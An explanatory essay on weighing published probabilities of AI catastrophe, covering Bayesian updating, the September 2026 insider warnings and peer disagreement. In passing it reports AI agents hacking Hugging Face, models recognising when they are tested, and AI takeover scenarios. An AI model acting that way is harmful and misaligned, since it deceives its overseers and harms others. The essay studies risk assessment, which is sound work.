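# How much weight a single prominent thinker's estimate of AI catastrophe should get

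## What an estimate of AI catastrophe says and what it means to give it weight

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) is the probability of X. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum whose members like to put probabilities on their beliefs. For more than a decade it stayed among LessWrong users and AI researchers, who used it as shorthand and something of a dark joke. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, began to warn the public about AI. Interviewers now ask AI executives for their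 p(doom), and the answers appear in headlines and court testimony.

Anyone who hears an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe has to decide how much to change their own view in response. That is hard without knowing which outcome the estimate covers, and people often don't know this.

### The published range

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), lists a dozen estimates, ranging from 0% (the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Some of the best-known estimates are below, with their dates and the question each person seems to have been answering.

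| Person | Estimate | Date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | June 2024 | AI wipes out humanity |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% | July 2023 | "it turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" |
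| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 46% | April 2023 | humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute | 50% | October 2026 | catastrophe, if someone builds superintelligence |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | over 95% | in circulation by September 2025 | AI kills everyone |
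| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | June 2024 | human extinction within a hundred years |

The lowest and highest numbers are less firm than they look. LeCun prefers comparisons to percentages. He has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and that any guess is a wild one. "Under 0.01%" looks like a figure that list compilers derived from his comparisons. Yampolskiy gave 99.999999% in March 2024, three months before the 99.9% in the table. Yudkowsky told a New York Times reporter that the chance of AI killing the reporter was 99.5%, according to a September 2025 profile that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted.

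The list is also not a representative sample of expert opinion, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom put a number on it, and some who take it seriously refuse to. Google DeepMind's chief AI officer, for example, would say only "not zero" in Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026).

### Different questions under one name

Grey and Segerie give three reasons why the estimates are hard to compare: many people don't give a timeframe, people define "doom" differently, and the answers depend heavily on assumptions about how AI and the institutions around it will develop.

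Estimates of AI catastrophe differ most visibly in which event counts as a catastrophe. Some people mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a probability of 5–50%, "depending on the definition of doom", and included cases where humans destroy themselves and AI only plays a part.

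The deadlines in these estimates are just as loose. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects several examples. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind put her chance of dying from AI before 2100 at about 20%. In 2011, Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, gave "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave even odds over an undefined period. A constant risk of 10% per decade compounds to about 65% over a century, so an estimate of 10% for the next ten years is much more alarming than one of 10% for the next hundred.

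An estimate also depends on whether it assumes that anyone builds the dangerous technology. Irving's 50% assumes that somebody creates superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Suppose another person agrees with Irving about how dangerous that would be, but puts the chance of anyone building it this century at 40% and sees no other route to catastrophe. That person's p(doom) for the century is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. On a list of estimates, the two would appear to disagree sharply. Bengio reached his 20% from inputs of this kind, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade.

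The same companion site makes a related objection, that a single number hides what the speaker expects society to do. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think nothing could prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think the world could prevent it but won't. The site argues that if listeners mistake the second view for the first, high numbers could become self-fulfilling by leading people to give up. That seems right, but it is a reason to state several probabilities, each with its assumed policy, rather than none.

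### Christiano's several numbers and Amodei's one

Paul Christiano did state several. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), had quoted a few figures on a podcast and seen listeners misread them. In April 2023 he published a breakdown:

- He gave 22% to an AI takeover, a world governed by AI systems that do not share human values. Of this, 15 points came from systems that humans build and 7 from later systems that AI builds.
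- He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9.
- He gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. That adds the 22 points of takeover, the 9 points of other deaths, and 15 more for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia.

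So a reporter could truthfully give Christiano's p(doom) as about 20% or about 50%. A newspaper headline that May used 50%. Grey and Segerie print 46% in the same column as Hinton's 10–20%, which makes Christiano look more than twice as pessimistic as Hinton. But Christiano's 20% is his estimate that most people die, and it is at the top of Hinton's range. He also puts half of his takeover probability on outcomes where most people survive.

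Estimates also depend on assumptions about efforts to prevent catastrophe. Christiano put the probability of takeover by human-built systems at 15% if people try to prevent it, and nearer 50% if they don't. He asked readers to treat all these figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He did not recommend deferring even to the 15%, the only estimate related to his day job, let alone to the others.

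His later statements don't include percentages. In September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He also wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Both statements sound graver than the 2023 list, but the first concerns the very near term and the second is conditional, so neither can be used to update the earlier 22%.

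Amodei's 25%, by contrast, came to look more precise than it was. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on 17 September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The two add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling outcome. He was using the numbers to convey a mood. But the same article defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and a reader could easily take the 25% to mean that.

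In 2023, when Amodei's figure was 10–25%, The Blaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* had already relayed it as the chance of AI "destroying humanity". Experts do this too. While answering a question about extinction risk in pre-trial testimony in December 2025, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, mentioned an economist's 25% and placed Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind "in this range". PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the exchange. Hassabis had said only that the probability was above zero, and Pichai, in the remark Axios quotes, called the risk "actually pretty high" without giving a number.

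### Credence, odds and scores

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event would pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Such a bet wouldn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. A credence is not a measured frequency. Axios notes that people inside an AI lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while the public hears it as it would hear a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

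Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A credence of 20% is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. Odds show differences that percentages obscure near 0% and 100%. Yampolskiy's two figures from 2024 differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1 and 99.999999% means odds of about 100 million to 1. The second claim needs a hundred thousand times as much evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares's site similarly calls 99.999% confidence insane and denies that Yudkowsky has it.

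A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, a weather forecaster who says "20%" on a hundred days is well calibrated at 20% if it rains on about twenty of them. Calibration alone is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who knew only that it rains on 20% of days in the area could achieve it by saying "20%" every day.

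The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 on a dry day and 0.64 on a wet one. If it rains one day in five, the forecaster who says 20% every day averages 0.16, while someone who says 80% before wet days and 5% before dry ones averages 0.01.

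### One's own view and the view after listening to others

People who state a p(doom) rarely say whether they have already adjusted it for what other people think. An independent impression is the credence a person reaches from the arguments and evidence alone, while an all-things-considered view also takes other people's opinions into account. One forecaster's post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, reports 42.22% for the first and 17.42% for the second, so adjusting for other people's opinions cut the odds by a factor of about three and a half. The all-things-considered figure had risen over the previous year, mostly because the forecaster had changed the method of adjustment and only modestly because of new evidence about AI. Hinton has also given two estimates, above 50% on his own reading and 10–20% once he allows for colleagues who disagree.

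The all-things-considered view is the right one for making a bet or a decision. Independent impressions are usually better for combining several people's opinions, because adjusted views count the same opinion more than once. Suppose one famous thinker puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and four colleagues, each judging independently, put it at 2%. The average of the five is 11.6%. If the four first move to 10% out of respect for the famous thinker, the average rises to 18%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

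### Three things "weight" can mean

Giving weight to a thinker's estimate might mean taking a weighted average of it and one's own. A listener who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% and gives a weight of one fifth to a well-known thinker's estimate of 50% would end up at 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%.

Giving an estimate weight might instead mean how far a listener updates on hearing it. That depends on how much more likely the thinker would be to say "50%" if the world were heading for catastrophe than if it were not. If the thinker would be twice as likely to say it, Bayes' rule doubles the listener's odds from 1:19 (5%) to 2:19 (about 9.5%). If the listener already knew that this thinker says 50% to everyone, hearing it again should change nothing, though the estimate can still count in the listener's average. A lifelong sceptic who suddenly said 10% might warrant a large update.

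Finally, giving an estimate weight might mean letting it influence a decision, which can be entirely separate from how much it changes one's credence. Russell testified that the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable is closer to 1 in 100 million per year. If a 25% estimate gets one thousandth of the weight in an average, and every other estimate is zero, the average is 0.025%. Over a century, that comes to 2.5 in a million per year, or 250 times Russell's limit. For someone who accepts that limit, the risk is too high whether the thinker gets a tenth of the weight or half of it. For someone who sets the limit elsewhere, perhaps because slower AI progress would also lead to deaths, the choice between a tenth and half may determine whether the risk is acceptable.

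### Why nobody can score these forecasts in time

The usual way to judge a forecaster is to wait and compute a Brier score. This fails for extinction because nobody would be left to compute the score if it happened, and survival would often do little to distinguish between forecasters. If humanity is fine in 2100, a forecaster who had said 10% will have given that outcome a probability of 90%, and one who had said 0.01% will have given it 99.99%. The evidence would favour the second over the first by a factor of only 1.11. Survival would count heavily against Yampolskiy, whose 99.9% estimate gave it one chance in a thousand, but it would barely separate Hinton from LeCun. It would also come decades too late to help anyone decide what to do about AI.

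There is no accepted method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Russell testified that he could not say where the widely quoted estimates come from, beyond a person's best guess given everything that person understands. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

The weight an estimate gets therefore has to depend on indirect evidence: the person's record on questions that resolve sooner, the quality of their argument, what they know that others do not, and whether people who reasoned separately reached similar estimates. All of this evidence is imperfect. In 2021, for example, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters with proven records predict the best AI model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%, as Grey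 and Segerie recount. That error is a reason to trust such forecasters less on the speed of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about how far to trust their p(doom), which also depends on whether people can control the systems.

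## September 2026: an Anthropic researcher puts extinction above 10% within a decade

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

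Coxon gave no probability. Less than 90 minutes after Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and was not resigning, replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Hubinger's post had 40 million views by the time Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced both posts. Coxon's later passed 150 million, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

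Readers soon mixed up the two statements. *Stop trusting the extinction math*, by the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which is roughly Coxon's, but Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. His "more than 10%" is also a minimum, so it could mean 11% or 60%.

### Who backed the warning and who objected

Much of the support came from people in the same field. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising highly capable AI systems, wrote that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, wrote that nobody has a viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself. Paul Christiano, who was about to join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, also backed the warning and said most people could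 die if humans lost control of superintelligence. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a "not unreasonable" estimate, but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one.

The case for taking the warning seriously depends little on the 10% figure, because employees of competing companies, including some whose job is to solve the problem, said publicly that they have no solution. According to The Next Web, Anthropic responded that it builds its models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, which could be true even if Hubinger is right.

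Some critics rejected the danger itself. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, called the warning a "doom loop". His department was then fighting Anthropic in court. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, said he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone.

Other critics objected to the number, most clearly Jake Gold, a software engineer, in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). Gold says most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it rests on the kind of evidence that expert estimates usually have. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a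 record of predicting one. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong, but without giving a percentage.

Gold is right about how people hear the number, but without it, listeners can't tell whether someone who says "AI could kill all humans" means a 0.01% chance or a 90% chance. The objection also applies to confident reassurance. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks the labs are out of touch, wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the probability of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but he has no record of past extinctions to go on either.

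In *The contagion of fear*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) argues that the public has to trust domain experts at some level, and that when experts sow fear, it spreads much more readily than any evidence that follows. Coelho Mollo (2026) quotes this passage with approval. Cantrill recalls a prank he and some friends played as first-year students, when they told a packed computer lab that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, yanked out cables and ran from the room, and the pranksters could not calm them. But Cantrill and his friends knew there was no virus, whereas there is little sign that Hubinger doubts what he wrote. And if experts habitually kept frightening beliefs to themselves, people would have no reason to feel reassured when experts said nothing.

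The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what the forecast is for. He describes strategic planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't considered whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles, which mattered far more to the company. A probability of extinction has the same weakness, because a government can't use it to decide which danger to prepare for. Harford is more interested in forecasts of smaller losses, such as those AI forecasters now make, because people can check them.

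### What a warning adds to a listener's estimate

All these critics treat the 10% as a measurement and find that it is a poor one. A listener can instead treat Hubinger's post as testimony, an event that is more likely in some possible worlds than in others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × (probability of the warning if the danger is real ÷ probability of the warning if it is not)

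The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 takes a listener from 5% to about 9.5%, as in the earlier example. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the listener thinks 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. If someone like Hubinger would give the warning in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 40% of the safe ones, a ratio of 2, the listener would hear it in 40 dangerous worlds and 380 safe ones. About 9.5% of those 420 worlds are dangerous. A ratio of 5 would take the listener to about 21%, and a ratio of 1 would leave the estimate at 5%.

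This calculation doesn't use Hubinger's figure. If he had said 30%, and that statement had also been twice as likely in a dangerous world, the listener would still have ended up at 9.5%.

The figure can matter indirectly, if the listener knows the speaker's earlier estimate. Suppose Hubinger had also been at 5% when he joined Anthropic, and what he saw there took him to 10%. His odds went from 1:19 to 1:9, so his evidence had a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. A listener who trusted his reasoning, and didn't already have any of that evidence, should apply the same ratio and end up at 10% too. But if Hubinger was at 10% before he joined and nothing he saw there changed his mind, his figure doesn't reflect anything he learned inside the company. So it would be more useful for interviewers to ask AI researchers how their p(doom) has changed, and why, than to ask only what it is.

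### What insiders know

The best reason to think the likelihood ratio is well above 1 is that people at AI companies have private knowledge. They work with models the public has not seen, and they would be the first to be alarmed if those models gave cause for it.

Coxon claimed less inside knowledge than the coverage suggested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He did say that models now know when they are being tested, which he called "a daily fact" of working with them. On CNN he said that AI making itself more intelligent scared him more than anything current models can do. That is a forecast, and outsiders can assess the argument for it too. Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for giving no examples of AI slipping out of control or of managers ignoring warnings, and quoted the journalist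 Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting". The criticism is fair if Coxon was alleging misconduct, but his central claim was about what his colleagues believe, and several of them confirmed it within a day.

Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is more reliable testimony than his 10% estimate. As head of alignment science, he would almost certainly know about such a plan, and he had little reason to deny it, so a listener can be fairly confident that there was none. For extinction to follow, someone has to build superintelligence before anyone works out how to align it, it has to turn out hostile or indifferent to people, and it has to succeed in killing them. Hubinger has no comparable inside knowledge about whether those things will happen.

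Listeners should also avoid counting evidence twice. Coxon told Axios that recent cyber incidents at AI labs had made the danger evident. In the best-known incident, from July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone who already raised their estimate because of that hack shouldn't raise it again because an insider mentions it.

Marks's remark about seniority could be evidence of private knowledge, since senior people see more, or it could reflect who joined early. Lambert notes in Interconnects that many insiders were among the first to bet on AI's rapid progress and have repeatedly been right. Such people would be senior by now, and they would expect dramatic progress whatever the latest internal model could do. Lambert acknowledges their record but thinks they overestimate how much AI will speed up its own development.

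### Money and careers

Warnings like these would be almost useless as evidence if researchers would give them for money whether or not they believed them. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. According to the marketing theory, warning investors that a product might end the world shows them how powerful it is.

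Coxon's finances don't fit that theory well. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Drake Thomas, who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Saying that was easier than leaving as Coxon did, as Zeteo's journalists hinted when they asked what Thomas would do after the listing. Coxon's warning also put the listing at risk. David Sacks, who chairs the US President's council of science advisers, said Anthropic should have to pause the listing until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

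A week later, on 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about existential risk from AI. The mathematician Ben Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. The organisers did not let people who had collaborated with the AI industry sign, which excluded Terence Tao, who supported the letter and published Green's post on his blog. This rule makes the signatories much harder to accuse of marketing. They can vouch for the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, but they have no special knowledge of whether anyone can control the AI that results.

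Giving up money shows that a person is sincere, which removes one reason to ignore them, but it doesn't show that they are right. Even if a listener is certain that Coxon meant every word, the likelihood ratio still depends on how often a sincere person in his job would reach the same belief if AI were safe.

### How worried people come to be the ones speaking

People who fear AI are more likely than others to take jobs in AI safety, and journalists who want a comment on AI safety ask the people with those jobs. Even if AI were perfectly safe, we might therefore hear warnings of extinction quite often, and the head of alignment science at a large AI company would probably still be someone who had worried about extinction for years. Hearing that this person is worried should then change a listener's estimate very little.

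Coxon looks like better evidence on this point because he worked on making models more capable, a job that should attract people who are less afraid of them. But fear can also draw people into that work. The software engineer Sean Goedecke says many AI researchers believe that the first lab to reach superintelligence will be able to stop every other lab. Someone who believes this and trusts their own lab more than its rivals has a reason to work hard on the technology they fear.

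Once at a lab, people also influence one another. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that staff at the leading labs, and at Anthropic especially, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. This affects how much weight the nine insiders listed in Zeteo's article should get together. If each were an independent witness with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 2^9, or 512, and a listener who started at 5% would end up at 96%. If all nine had picked up their view from the same conversations, the combined ratio would still be 2, and the listener would end up at 9.5%. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably much closer to 9.5% given how much these people talk to each other.

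The press also filters whose views the public hears. Suppose 2,000 people work in relevant jobs, and each has a 0.4% chance of going public with a dire warning if the danger is real and a 0.2% chance if it isn't. A warning from one person picked in advance would have a likelihood ratio of 2. But the chance that at least one of the 2,000 speaks out is 99.97% in the dangerous world and 98.2% in the safe one. A listener who learns only that somebody at an AI lab has given a warning should therefore use a ratio of 1.02, which raises an estimate of 5% to 5.1%. Knowing how many people would agree if asked would be more informative. Lambert thinks a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views, but is not sure it is a majority.

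The size of the audience is even weaker evidence of the danger. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. His explanation is that by September the public had turned against data centres and was ready to hear bad news about AI. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true.

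Warnings seem to spread further when they include a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that humanity would be "quite lucky" to get through the current pace of development, but that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction. In Zeteo's snapshot, his post had about half a million views, compared with 40 million for Hubinger's. The comparison is rough, because Wolfe was replying to Hubinger and has a different job, but it fits the idea that audiences prefer a percentage to an admission of ignorance.

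How much anyone should have changed their estimate in September 2026 therefore depends on what they already knew. A reader who had followed the field knew that many safety researchers gave figures of 10% or more, so another such figure should have barely changed their estimate. The admission about the missing plan might have changed it a little. Axios described millions of people discovering that week that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. For someone who had assumed that the people building AI thought it was safe, a likelihood ratio of 2 seems reasonable.

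### What 500 people did with expert opinion

Real listeners don't work through Bayes' rule, and one small experiment suggests that they can respond to expert opinion in a surprising way. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from the research group AI Impacts, describes four online polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. The control argument was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

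In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Excluding the control, the average rose by about 1.3%. The argument from expert opinion ranked last of the eleven arguments at raising estimates, below even the one about music.

The wording may explain this. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but their own estimates had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%. As commenters pointed out, people who had said 24% would naturally lower their estimates after learning that experts say 5%. That could be rational if they had assumed experts were more worried. By the same logic, a person at 24% who averaged their view with Hubinger's might have come away from his post less worried, despite its tone.

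The experiment is weak evidence. AI Impacts calls it small and scrappy. The 500 participants were split among eleven arguments, so only about 45 read each one, and some of the changes were noise because people struggle to hit the same number twice on a slider. The experiment also tested the effect of citing an anonymous group of experts. A commenter on LessWrong, where *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* also appeared, suggested repeating it with named people such as Hinton and LeCun, which would be a much better test of how a prominent thinker's estimate affects the public.

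### Gowers reads the arguments

The mathematician Timothy Gowers found a way to use other people's worry about AI that doesn't require a likelihood ratio. Gowers won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1998. Jacob Tsimerman won it in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded an institute for mathematicians who want to work on the problem and asked Gowers to join its advisory panel.

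In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had always been more anxious about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him about AI and that he had thought about it much less than they had. He mentions that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view in some circles. He started reading rather than adopt that figure or average it with his own.

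Gowers admits he had put this off for fear of what he might conclude. If he came to believe the 30%, he would have to ask himself whether he could face his young grandson without making a big effort to reduce the risk. Discussions of bias in AI forecasts tend to focus on the speakers' motives, but listeners also have a strong motive to avoid conclusions that would disturb their peace.

He pictures the debate as layers of objections and replies, starting with the objections that occur to everyone at first. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks he was offering first-layer arguments that didn't interest Yudkowsky, and suspects this is partly why the recording never came out. Averaging his estimate with Yudkowsky's that day would have raised it without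 improving his weak arguments.

This approach suits people with time and training, and a busy minister can't follow it in full. But it takes much less evidence to justify a week of reading than a new probability estimate. Gowers notes that if mathematicians could cut the risk by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Someone who thinks Tsimerman is probably wrong can still accept that arithmetic and read the book.

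## Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers: how far to move toward people who disagree

While Gowers read the arguments of people who were worried about AI, Geoffrey Hinton, who already knew the arguments well, lowered his estimate because other people were less worried. In June 2024, he told METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He said he doesn't give that figure because other people think the risk is lower. Taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know", he thought something like 10–20% was plausible.

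His odds therefore fell by a factor of four or more, from at least 1:1 to between 1:9 and 1:4. In the debate over what they call peer disagreement, philosophers have argued since the mid-2000s about whether anyone should move that far, or at all, on learning that equally capable people disagree with them.

Hinton may not have moved toward the people who disagree with him. Someone who has fully adjusted for other people's opinions no longer believes their first number and only remembers that the arguments alone seemed to support it. But Hinton said he "actually" thought the risk was over 50%, so he may still have believed that and offered 10–20% as a fair summary of his field's views. In that case the lower range reflects his acquaintances' opinions more than his own. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the higher figure, while news reports usually give only the lower one.

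### What Hinton has said since

For a while, Hinton gave the same range for different outcomes. In December 2024 he put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. The Guardian reported this under the headline *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024), although he had given METR the same range six months earlier. In a 2025 CBS interview, quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gave 10–20% for AI taking over, which people might survive.

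In the BBC interview of September 2026, Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not unreasonable". The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) says he endorsed a probability of over 10%, but the words it quotes are "a 10% chance". He also told the BBC that it would be foolish to say 1%, and that the danger had come closer. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, says he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less.

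The shorter deadline matters more than the percentage. If the risk is the same every year, 10–20% over thirty years is about 0.35–0.74% a year, and 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year. So although Hinton's number had apparently fallen to the bottom of his old range, the yearly risk it implies is 1.4 to 3 times as high. But the ten-year figure was somebody else's estimate that Hinton agreed with, which is weak evidence that his own estimate of the yearly risk rose that much.

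Hinton has since moved away from numbers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the 10–20% was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific (Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. In November he told Channel 4 News only that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity (Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

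### The restaurant bill

The best-known argument for moving toward people who disagree comes from David Christensen's paper *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). In his example, five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One works it out in her head and is confident that each person owes $43. Another, who is just as good at mental arithmetic, is equally confident that it's $45. Christensen says the first friend should become much less sure of $43 and take $45 about as seriously, even before either finds a mistake, because one of them has made one and she has no reason to think it was the other friend.

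The two friends are epistemic peers. Thomas Kelly, whose 2005 paper *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* takes the opposite side, defines peers as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question, and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Adam Elga uses a simpler test in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), where you count someone as a peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

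Richard Feldman holds in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007) that a body of evidence supports only one attitude to a claim, either belief, disbelief or suspended judgement. So if two peers have shared all their evidence and still disagree, at least one has misread it. Since neither can tell which, both should suspend judgement, like a detective who has equally strong evidence against two suspects and knows that only one is guilty. Many philosophers reject the premise and think the same evidence can reasonably support more than one attitude. Their view is easy to accept when two people put the risk from AI at 10% and 20%, but much harder when they put it at 50% and less than 0.01%.

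Elga calls his own position the equal weight view. When an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should match the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in such a disagreement. If you would have expected to be right four times in five, you can stay 80% confident. The view requires equal weight, and so 50% confidence, only when you already regarded the adviser as an equal.

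Elga argues that favoring your own verdict over that of an equally good judge has an absurd consequence. Suppose two equally good judges watch a hundred close horse races and disagree about the winner of each. The first judge remains 70% confident in her own verdict each time. By her own reckoning, she was probably right in about 70 races and her colleague in about 30. She could then conclude that she is the better judge, even though nobody has checked the results.

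Sticking to your view against a true peer also makes your forecasts less accurate. Suppose two forecasters are each right in half of their disagreements, with the first always saying 90% and the second 10%. If the first forecaster stays at 90%, the average Brier score is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41. Moving to 50% would improve it to 0.25, since lower scores are better. But if the first forecaster is right in 80% of the disagreements, staying at 90% scores 0.17 and moving to 50% would be a mistake, so how far to move depends mostly on whether the other person really is a peer.

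### Judging a peer without using the disputed argument

Christensen therefore adds a rule that philosophers call independence. When you decide how far to trust someone who disagrees with you, you have to set aside your own reasoning on the disputed question. Otherwise you could dismiss anyone who thinks the risk is low by reasoning that the risk is high, so they are wrong, and so they are not your peer.

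Independence doesn't require taking every answer seriously. Christensen considers a friend who says that each person's share of the bill is $450, which is more than the whole table owes. The friend who got $43 can stay confident for reasons that don't rely on the calculation behind her answer. People almost never make a mistake when checking that a share is smaller than the total, and she knows that she is sober and isn't joking, but can't be sure of the same about her friend.

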